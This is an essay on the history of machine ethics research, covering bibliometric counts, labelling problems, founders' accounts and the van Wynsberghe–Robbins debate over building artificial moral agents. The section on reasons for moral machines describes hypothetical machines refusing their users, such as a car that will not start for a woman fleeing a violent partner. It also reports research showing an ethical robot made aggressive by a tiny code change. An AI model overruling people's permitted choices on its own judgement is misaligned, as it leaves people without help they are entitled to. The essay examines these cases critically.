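Studies that count publications on AI ethics as a whole cover much more than machine ethics, and their totals differ widely. Four of them show the range: *AI Ethics* (Borenstein, Grodzinsky and colleagues, 2021), *A Worldwide Bibliometric Analysis of Publications on Artificial Intelligence and Ethics* (Chuang, Chang and colleagues, 2022), *Charting the Landscape of Artificial Intelligence Ethics* (Qiu, Cheng and Huang, 2025), and *Bibliometric insights into artificial intelligence's ethical and social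 dynamics* (Korobkova, Masalimova and colleagues, 2025).

| Study | Database | Subject or search words | Period | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Borenstein and colleagues** | Google Scholar, titles only | "AI" or "artificial intelligence", with "ethics" or "ethical" | 1985 to part of 2020 | 951 |
| **Chuang and colleagues** | Microsoft Academic Graph | "artificial intelligence" and "ethics" | Seven decades, to July 2021 | 1,585 |
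| **Qiu and colleagues** | Web of Science: titles, abstracts and keywords | Words beginning "ethic", with "artificial intelligence" or "intelligent" | 2015–2025 | 6,084 |
| **Korobkova and colleagues** | Scopus | Ethical and social aspects of AI | 2014–2024 | 234 |

The last two studies cover nearly the same decade, yet one total is 26 times the other, so the difference between figures from any two of these studies doesn't measure growth.

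Only Borenstein and colleagues give a count for every year. They found three titles from before 1998, one each in 1985, 1986 and 1991. Annual counts stayed in single figures until 2014, then rose from 21 in 2016 to 45, 128 and 334 in the next three years, and 342 in the part of 2020 that the search covered. About 85% of the titles date from 2018 or later. The counts show no earlier peak that this growth could have revived, but Google Scholar's coverage of old papers is patchy, and three titles are too few to show a rise or fall around the second AI winter.

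This search also finds very little of the machine ethics literature. It found two titles for 2006, the year *IEEE Intelligent Systems* published eight main articles on the subject, so it missed at least six of them. One of those was Moor's *The Nature, Importance, and Difficulty of Machine Ethics*, whose title contains neither "AI" nor "artificial intelligence".

The larger totals have other problems. Chuang and colleagues report that the United States produced 286 articles, or 47.59% of all papers. But 286 is 18% of their total of 1,585, so the percentage must refer to a subset of about 600. The most productive author in their data is Oussama Khatib, a roboticist known mainly for controlling robots' movements, which suggests that the search picked up a good deal of ordinary robotics.

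Qiu and colleagues report that publications grew from 11 in 2017 to 84 in 2021 and peaked in 2023. Those figures can hardly come from the same set as the 6,084 articles, which would average more than 500 a year. The second most common journal among the 6,084 is *BMJ Open*, with 98 articles. It publishes plans for medical studies, and the abstracts of these plans have a standard heading, "Ethics and dissemination". A plan to test whether AI can read chest scans would therefore match the search even if its only ethical content was a note about the hospital's approval.

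A further analysis by Gao, Haverly and colleagues (2024), also called *AI Ethics*, divides two decades of the literature into three phases: incubation, making machines human-like, and making them human-centred. Machine ethics fits best in the second phase. The analysis is more useful for showing what changed than how much.

The number of titles about robot ethics peaked in 2019, while the number about AI ethics was still rising in 2020. Researchers may have lost interest in robots, or they may have kept asking similar questions under the more fashionable name of AI ethics.

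### Growth in number and growth in share

Even an accurate count of papers can mislead, because AI research as a whole has grown so fast. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) reports 1,206 papers at five leading conferences in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024, so a topic with a constant share of those papers would have grown about tenfold. One of the five conferences, IJCAI, did not meet in 2014, so the true growth was somewhat less. Tolmeijer and colleagues found four papers from 2014. If machine ethics had kept pace with these conferences, a similar search should find about 40 from 2024.

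The best recent figures for separating the two kinds of growth come from Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, who argue that AI safety research ignores harm to Black people. They classified 69,290 papers from ten conferences on AI, language processing and AI ethics. Under "ethics", they put research on harms that AI causes to people and groups, such as discrimination or loss of privacy. Under "safety", they put work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems. Because they counted every paper at the same conferences each year, it is easy to calculate shares:

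| | 2020 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All papers** | 6,946 | 20,160 | 2.9 times |
| **Ethics papers** | 318 | 1,213 | 3.8 times |
| **Ethics share** | 4.6% | 6.0% | 1.3 times |
| **Safety papers** | 34 | 1,282 | 38 times |
| **Safety share** | 0.5% | 6.4% | 13 times |

The rows are related by

growth in number = growth in all papers × growth in share.

The number of ethics papers grew by a factor of about 3.8, because the conferences published about 2.9 times as many papers overall and the share on ethics rose by a factor of about 1.3. If that share had stayed at 4.6%, there would have been about 923 ethics papers in 2025. Conference growth therefore accounts for about 605 of the 895 extra ethics papers, and the higher share accounts for the other 290.

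The choice of years also matters. From 2021 to 2024, 2,695 of 42,184 papers were ethics papers, or 6.4%. The share in 2025 was slightly lower than that, although the number of ethics papers was 80% higher than the yearly average for those four years. One could therefore use this table honestly to argue either that ethics was booming or that it had stalled.

Safety's share, by contrast, rose thirteenfold, so hardly any of its growth was due to larger conferences. Most of the change came late, with 160 papers in 2023, 580 in 2024 and 1,282 in 2025, when safety overtook ethics.

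AI ethics also seems to have grown as a share of AI research during its earlier boom. Borenstein and colleagues' count of titles increased 34-fold between 2015 and 2020, even with 2020 incomplete, while the number of AI papers on arXiv increased about sixfold. The two figures come from different collections, but the gap is too wide for that to explain it. No such comparison exists for machine ethics, because nobody has published a yearly count of its papers alongside a matching count of all AI papers.

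Silva and Oduro used a language model to sort the papers by title and abstract, and a second model to check a sample. The two models agreed 98% of the time on whether a paper concerned ethics or safety, but only 85% of the time on whether that concern was central enough for the paper to count. One of the researchers then reviewed the 131 cases where the models disagreed and kept the original label in 96. Such errors could noticeably shift the ethics share but could not produce a thirteenfold rise.

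### How the label changes the count

Silva and Oduro chose a language model over keywords because words like "alignment" have more than one meaning. In image processing, "alignment" means lining up two pictures. A bigger problem with keywords is that authors can discuss a subject without naming it.

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible AI*, searched the titles and keywords of AI papers from 2015 to October 2023 for words connected with responsibility, including fairness, reliability, bias, security and privacy. They found 17,799 papers, of which only 380, about 2%, used the term "responsible AI". The total is surely too high, because the search term "discriminat*" also matches "discriminative", a routine word for a type of statistical model. Counting only the 380 would leave out papers on fair or private AI that don't use the term "responsible AI".

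Keyword searches also miss papers on machine ethics and value alignment. In *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) reviewed papers up to November 2023. They selected 128 of 734 Scopus results and added 44 papers from the reference lists of those 128, so again about a quarter of the final 172 came from outside the keyword search.

McKinlay and colleagues describe machine ethics as closely related to value alignment, and the papers they examined frequently cited Wallach and Allen's *Moral Machines*. Yet they date serious publication on value alignment from about 2015, a decade after the Arlington symposium. Counting only work labelled "value alignment" would therefore make the subject seem new in 2015, while counting only "machine ethics" would miss many of the people who took it up afterwards.

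A paper can enter or leave a count when its authors rename it. A title search for "machine ethics" would find the first version of the Delphi paper but not the revised one, though both describe the same system.

Research on aligning language models seldom uses the term "machine ethics". *Constitutional AI*, for example, fits the definition well, but a search for the seven labels would probably miss it. Companies' preferred wording adds to the problem. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) reports that 31 of 180 OpenAI publications (17%) used the language of ethics, and that "safety" largely replaced it in texts for a wider public. In at least one publication, the language of ethics included a citation of the ETHICS dataset.

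Sorting papers by meaning instead of keywords doesn't solve this, because somebody still has to choose the categories. Silva and Oduro use 39, and none is machine ethics. The nearest are normative and philosophical foundations (313 papers), which they place under ethics, and alignment training (398) and scalable oversight and value learning (132), which they place under safety. Together these contain 843 papers, or 1.2% of the collection. Most of those papers are probably not strictly about machine ethics, and some machine ethics papers will be in other categories. Still, the figure suggests that work close to the old field is now much more common than the reviews of "machine ethics" imply, but remains a tiny part of AI research.

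*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) divides the literature in yet another way. Its 1,775 AI ethics papers come from two conferences, AIES and FAccT, while its 1,780 AI safety papers come from an existing collection and from a list of laboratories and researchers. Under this scheme, a paper on a robot's moral choices could count as ethics if it was presented at AIES, or as safety if its authors worked for a listed laboratory. The two totals are nearly equal, but they don't measure the relative size of the fields.

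New labels keep appearing, such as "agentic AI", now a popular name for systems that plan and act with little supervision. The field's founders worried about this kind of machine. *(No) Separation of Concerns* (2026) reports that a search for work on AI agents in PhilPapers, an index of philosophical writing, returned 140 papers on 1 October 2026, 46 of which also matched a search for ethics. A paper written today about when the hospital robot should nag its patient could easily be among those 46 but missing from every count of machine ethics.

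## Why the field grew: citations, founders' accounts and disputed reasons

Counts of papers show when machine ethics grew, but not why. Citations can help explain the growth because they record who had read whom. The founders' recollections and their published arguments for building moral machines can also help, although the reasons researchers give in public may not be what got them started.

### Who had read whom

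The closest thing to a citation history of machine ethics is Harris's *The History of AI Rights Research* (2022), which traces how academics came to ask whether AI systems could have rights. Research on AI rights is a neighbouring subject that treats machines as moral *patients*, which people can wrong, whereas machine ethics studies them as moral agents.

Harris started with 294 publications from an earlier systematic search, then followed reference lists to earlier work and Google Scholar's citation links to later work. Harris had no strict rules about what to include, but was more likely to discuss a work in detail if it seemed to have arisen independently of the others. The works discussed in detail were therefore bound to include many that seemed independent.

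Harris also searched the full text of 270 of the publications for names and phrases, including these:

| Search term | Texts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| **"Science fiction"** | 101 | 37.4% |
| **"Robot ethics"** | 91 | 33.7% |
| **Asimov** | 71 | 26.3% |
| **"Machine ethics"** | 70 | 25.9% |
| **Wallach** | 60 | 22.2% |
| **Anderson** | 59 | 21.9% |
| **"European Parliament"** | 30 | 11.1% |
| **"Ethics for Machines"** (Hall's essay) | 8 | 3.0% |

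Nobody checked the matches by hand. A phrase in a reference list counts as much as a chapter on the subject, and some matches for "Anderson" may refer to other people with that surname. Still, the counts for "machine ethics" and "robot ethics" add up to 161 (91 + 70), so at most 161 of the 270 texts used either phrase and at least 109 (40%) used neither.

Groups working on overlapping subjects often seemed unaware of one another. Four authors wrote about legal rights for computers or robots between 1981 and 1992, and none cited any of the others. The first of their articles was cited only seven times before 2007. Later authors regularly complained that hardly anyone had studied the subject, and Harris suspects this is partly because the founders of machine ethics and roboethics defined their fields in a way that left it out. The 2005 Arlington symposium nevertheless accepted two papers on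 the subject, including one on whether the Universal Declaration of Human Rights should extend to humanoid robots.

When people repeatedly take up a subject without having read one another, the cause is probably something outside the literature. Harris suggests it is the spread of AI and robots. The early machine ethics authors fit this pattern, since they hardly cited one another. But Gips, Clarke, and Weld and Etzioni all cited Asimov, so they had more in common than technology.

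The study is useful for machine ethics mainly because it offers possible causes and ways to test them. Its 25.9% figure describes what people who write about AI rights mention. It doesn't measure how many people work on machine ethics or what they read. Harris works for the Sentience Institute, which wants more research on AI rights, and wrote the history partly to find ways of encouraging it.

### What the founders remember

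The 2021 interview by Anderson and colleagues introduces Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson as the "originators" of machine ethics. Michael Anderson dates the idea to the turn of the century. He thought that people who dismissed it as science fiction were underestimating how soon machines would act without supervision. The project therefore aimed to show that machines can do ethically significant things long before they are fully autonomous, that computers can represent and compute ethics, and that ethical principles can guide what machines do.

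The interview makes the field's origin look simpler than it was. Its reference list includes Clarke but not Gips, Danielson or Hall, although the Andersons had included work by all four in their 2011 collection. The interviewers may have compiled the list, so the founders may not be responsible for the omission. According to Harris, the philosopher David Gunkel reports that Michael Anderson credited Hall with introducing the term "machine ethics". Hall had drawn on Ray Kurzweil and Hans Moravec, who predicted machines far more intelligent than people. The field's name is therefore connected to the speculative writing that Michael Anderson remembers avoiding. The two accounts can both be true, because he could have adopted Hall's term without taking up that speculation.

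Founders' later opinions can also affect their memories. By 2021 Michael Anderson saw little difference between machine ethics and AI ethics, although the 2004 paper had carefully distinguished them. He also thought deep learning had little to offer machine ethics because data about ethics were so scarce. Later that year the Delphi team trained a model on 1.7 million moral judgements. The founders evidently did not foresee where much of the later growth would come from.

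Susan Leigh Anderson had long held that machines should not act alone where lives were at stake. She said that discussions with Edmond Awad, who led the Moral Machine study, helped persuade her that the public should have a say in how driverless cars behave in possibly fatal situations. A citation count would not explain this change of mind. She argued that giving the public a say might get people to accept the cars, which would kill fewer people than human drivers do. The Andersons and Awad published a paper together in 2020, so at least one of the older groups learned from the newer experiments.

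Winfield wrote his account much closer to the event. On Robohub in November 2013, he called his change of mind "a slow conversion from sceptic to believer". His earlier view is in print, so the evidence for the change doesn't rest on memory alone. He credited the change to a long-term collaborator, Michael Fisher, whom he thanked for doggedly arguing with him. Colin Allen likewise traced his first paper on the subject to a timely invitation from a journal.

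People remember conversations and invitations better than background conditions. A grant that paid for the laboratory where two colleagues argued may have mattered as much as the argument, even if neither thought to mention it. Neither Winfield nor the Andersons mention the AI winters. These accounts also come from people who stayed in the field, and someone who considered it in 2005 but chose another subject is unlikely to have given an interview about it.

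### Possible causes and their dates

The field's start, from Gips's paper in 1991 to the symposium in 2005, and its later growth both need explaining, and any cause must come before the development it explains. In the survey by Tolmeijer and colleagues, the number of papers describing ethical machines rose from 7 in 2009–13 to 28 in 2014–18.

| Possible cause | Dates | Early enough for the start? | Fits the later growth? |
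|---|---|---|---|
| **Recovery of AI** | Mid-1990s or about 2010 | Only on the earlier date, and not for the first papers | Yes |
| **Robots and cars nearing the market** | Mainly the 2010s | Only as an expectation | Yes |
| **Military money** | 2007 and 2014 | No | Partly |
| **Influential books** | 1992, 2008, 2011 and 2014 | Only Danielson's, in 1992 | Unclear |
| **News events** | 2006, 2007 and 2017 | No | Weakly |
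| **Growth of all academic publishing** | Throughout | Yes | Too slow |
| **Growth of AI publishing** | Mainly the 2010s | No | Yes |

The recovery of AI could explain the field's later growth, but not the work of the early 1990s, which appeared during the second winter. Harris looked through the many charts in the 2021 AI Index for one that resembled the growth of research on AI rights, and found that US government spending on AI contracts came fairly close. With that many charts, though, one was quite likely to match by luck.

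Robots were spreading by the time machine ethics expanded. *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (van Wynsberghe and Robbins, 2018) cites industry figures showing that sales of professional service robots rose from 32,939 in 2014 to 41,060 in 2015. But 27% of those were for defence, and a rise in sales doesn't show that any of the robots had moral decisions to make.

The large navy grant came in 2014, just before the rise in papers but far too late to explain the start. Counting how many of the 28 papers from 2014–18 acknowledge military funding would be a fair test of its effect on the later growth.

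Books are harder to judge because their influence can take years to appear. Harris found that Luciano Floridi's five most influential works on information ethics had more than 2,000 citations in total, but had averaged only 15 a year each in their first five years. After *Moral Machines* came out in late 2008, 7 new systems appeared in the next five years, compared with 12 in the previous five. There is no sign of a quick effect in these numbers, though they are small. In 2006, Allen, Wallach and Smit did credit Danielson's book, published fourteen years earlier, as a starting point.

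Most of the news stories came too late to explain the field's growth. In 2006 a paper for the British government suggested that robots might have rights within 20 to 50 years, and in 2007 South Korea proposed its robot ethics charter. In 2017 the European Parliament recommended a legal status for "electronic persons", and Saudi Arabia gave citizenship to a robot called Sophia. In Harris's search, the European Parliament and Sophia each appear in only 11% of the texts. A single story also seems more likely to cause a brief burst of papers than years of growth.

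Academic publishing as a whole has grown exponentially, so almost any subject would have grown a little. A rise from 7 papers to 28 over five years is an annual growth rate of

(28 / 7)^(1/5) − 1 ≈ 32%.

The growth of machine ethics matches that of AI publishing much better than that of academic publishing as a whole. The number of AI papers on arXiv grew by about 45% a year from 2015 to 2020, while the world's academic output would grow by only about 7% a year even if it doubled every ten years. The periods differ, and part of the arXiv rise may come from researchers posting more of their work there. But machine ethics could easily have reached 28 papers without attracting a larger share of AI researchers.

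Machine ethics was also part of a wider change in how ethicists approached technology. In the early 2000s they mostly studied technologies already in use, but in a 2005 essay Moor urged them to start earlier and to work with scientists and engineers. The US National Nanotechnology Initiative, which began in 2000, was already paying for research on ethical, legal and social implications, and other countries set up similar programmes. Moor published his classification of ethical machines a year after his essay, so he may well have had the same motive for both. This explanation fits the Andersons less well, because they presented their first paper before his essay appeared and their grants came from schemes for exploratory research.

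Müller proposes a more general explanation, that "technology drives ethics". He admits that this is in tension with the idea that many issues in digital ethics are older than digital technology. Prussian law, for instance, protected the privacy of letters in 1712. Technology might pose a new problem, reveal an old one or change people's moral views. He thinks people who grew up with digital technology worry less about privacy than older people do, which would be a rare example of a change in moral views.

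The thesis fits recent work on language models well, because researchers could hardly test the models' moral judgement before the models existed. But it fits the start of machine ethics badly, unless expecting a technology also counts, because in 2004 no robots on sale reasoned about ethics, and few needed to. Expectation alone can't be enough, though. Müller himself recalls that the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted in 1965 that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, and no field of machine ethics followed.

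By 2004, unlike in Simon's time, computers acted for people in ordinary life and computer ethics was an established field with journals and conferences. These changes, together with a few determined individuals, seem to explain the start of machine ethics research better than a recovery of AI does. The later growth needs less explanation because so much of AI was growing at the same time.

### Seven reasons and the replies

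Machine ethicists' arguments for their work don't necessarily explain why the field grew. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins, two ethicists at Delft University of Technology, collected the field's reasons for building artificial moral agents and rejected all of them. They say there are six reasons but discuss seven. Eight people, including the Andersons and Winfield, replied in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019). They answered separately and often disagreed with one another.

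*Such machines are inevitable.* Van Wynsberghe and Robbins distinguish being in a morally charged situation from having a moral role in it. A therapy dog works in a care home, but nobody expects it to reason about ethics. Their main example is Corti, a program that listens to emergency calls for signs of a heart attack and alerts the human operator, who decides what to do. If hospital robots can likewise leave the moral decisions to people, moral machines are not inevitable.

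Winfield agreed, and added that the only explicit ethical agents were a few laboratory prototypes. The Andersons replied that they had meant that autonomous machines were coming anyway and that what these machines did would matter ethically. Fabio Fossa, a philosopher, pointed out that Corti proves little because it isn't autonomous. If a program replaced the operator, it would take over the operator's moral decisions too, whether or not anybody had designed it to make them well. This is the best of the replies, but it supports a weaker claim than inevitability, because people can still decide not to automate the job.

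*Moral machines will prevent harm.* Van Wynsberghe and Robbins object that machines can be made safe without moral reasoning, as lawnmowers are with guards and lift doors with sensors. They argue that if the aim is to stop robots hurting people, engineers should build safe robots and call them safe. Calling a robot "moral" may help to sell it, they say, but is deceptive because it suggests that the robot cares about its user.

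Fossa answers with the case of a weak but clear-headed patient who decides to stop eating. Her robot keeps feeding her without injuring her, so it is safe, but many people would still think it was treating her wrongly. The Andersons gave the opposite case, a robot that rightly pushes a child over to stop him running in front of a car. These examples show that neither safety nor ethical behaviour guarantees the other. They don't show that the robot must do the ethical reasoning itself, because a designer could program it to stop feeding anyone who refuses food.

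*Robots are too complex to predict.* On this argument, a robot needs principles of its own if engineers cannot foresee what it will do. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins would instead restrict where it operates. For example, DeepMind's AlphaGo makes moves that surprise its designers, but it can't hurt anybody because it only plays Go. The philosopher Alejandro Rosas replied that restriction works only while a machine's knowledge is narrow. A machine that learns about the world in general, and can act in it, will also learn how to cause harm. Winfield rejected the original argument on different grounds, saying that every robot is somewhat unpredictable because the world is unpredictable.

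One reason given for building moral machines is that the public will trust them. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins argue that trust in an algorithm requires openness about how it works, trust in its designers requires a code of conduct, and trust in the development process requires standards and certificates. In their view, none of these requires a moral machine. They also think it inconsistent to call robots unpredictable and then ask people to trust them, but Erica Neely replied that people trust each other even though people are unpredictable too.

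In 2013 Winfield told an audience that an ethical robot had a good chance of winning more trust from its users. By 2019 he was sceptical and pointed out that nobody had tested the idea in field trials. He now wanted robots that could explain their behaviour, so that an elderly person, for example, could ask a care robot what it would do if she fell and get a plain answer.

One disputed reason for building moral machines is that they will refuse to help with wrongdoing. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins imagine a woman who has been drinking at home and tries to drive away from a violent partner, but her car detects the alcohol and will not start. In their milder example, an old man asks his robot for a fourth glass of wine. A machine that overrules people needs a reliable way to tell good requests from bad ones, and the same request can be good or bad depending on the context.

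Hardly anyone defended this reason as stated. Neely thought it a poor one because almost any object can be misused. She argued that the wine case depends on what the robot is for. A robot that merely extends its owner's reach should bring the glass, while one that the owner has asked to protect his health probably should not. Winfield drew the opposite conclusion, that ethical robots may be unusually dangerous in the wrong hands. He and Dieter Vanderelst had shown that altering less than one line of code could make an ethical robot competitive or aggressive.

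One disputed reason for building moral machines is that they would be more moral than people. Gips wrote that few people live as moral saints but a robot could. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that nobody can judge a machine morally superior without a standard of moral truth, and philosophers do not agree on one. They also argue that even if such machines were better, people who let them make moral decisions might lose the skill of doing so themselves.

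Rosas thought the demand for moral truth excessive, since people don't suspend human rights until philosophers have settled the foundations of ethics. The Andersons argued that evolution has biased people towards themselves and their own group, and that a machine need not inherit this bias. They would keep autonomous machines out of any area where there is no consensus on what is right. This restriction makes their position much safer, but their machines would be no use for the disagreements in which people most want help. Winfield thought it a fallacy that robots resolve dilemmas better than people, and he had good reason to, since his own robot dithered between two people in danger.

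*Building them will teach people about morality.* Van Wynsberghe and Robbins cite psychological evidence that emotion, evolution and irrelevant details of a situation strongly influence people's moral judgements. They conclude that a program built from an ethical theory reveals little about human morality. Winfield replied that his models test what a simple moral agent needs, such as the ability to predict the consequences of its own and others' actions. The Andersons expected their method to expose inconsistencies in what ethicists believe. Both sides could be right, because the objection is about how people actually think and the replies are about what morality requires.

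The eight respondents had no common motive. Adam Poulsen wanted to relieve a shortage of carers, Neely wanted to consider ethical problems before the technology arrived, and Winfield wanted to find out whether a computer could model moral behaviour. Poulsen also said that the seven reasons were justifications researchers had offered for their work, rather than its goals. If he was right, refuting those reasons would not necessarily lead researchers to stop the work.

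### Whether the critique changed anything

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins asked for a moratorium on selling robots that their makers claim can reason ethically. Winfield called this premature, because nobody had begun to develop such robots commercially. The call could therefore have had little immediate effect on sales.

Research did not slow down either, at least on reinforcement learning. A later article in the same debate, *Three Risks That Caution Against a Premature Implementation of Artificial Moral Agents*, again asks the field's supporters how their machines would bring about the social equality and moral improvement they promise.

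Winfield is the person most likely to have changed his mind, since he moved closer to van Wynsberghe and Robbins's position between 2013 and 2019. By 2019 he had come to doubt that ethical robots belonged in the real world and valued them mainly as scientific experiments. But the evidence he gave came from his own research. He published the rescue experiment in 2014, and he and Vanderelst presented their work on corrupting an ethical robot in 2018, the same year as the critique.

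AI companies have since written moral guidance for language models and sold access to those models. These products are closer to what the moratorium was meant to prevent than anything on sale in 2018. The proposal mentioned only robots, and nothing in the companies' published rules suggests that the companies knew of it.
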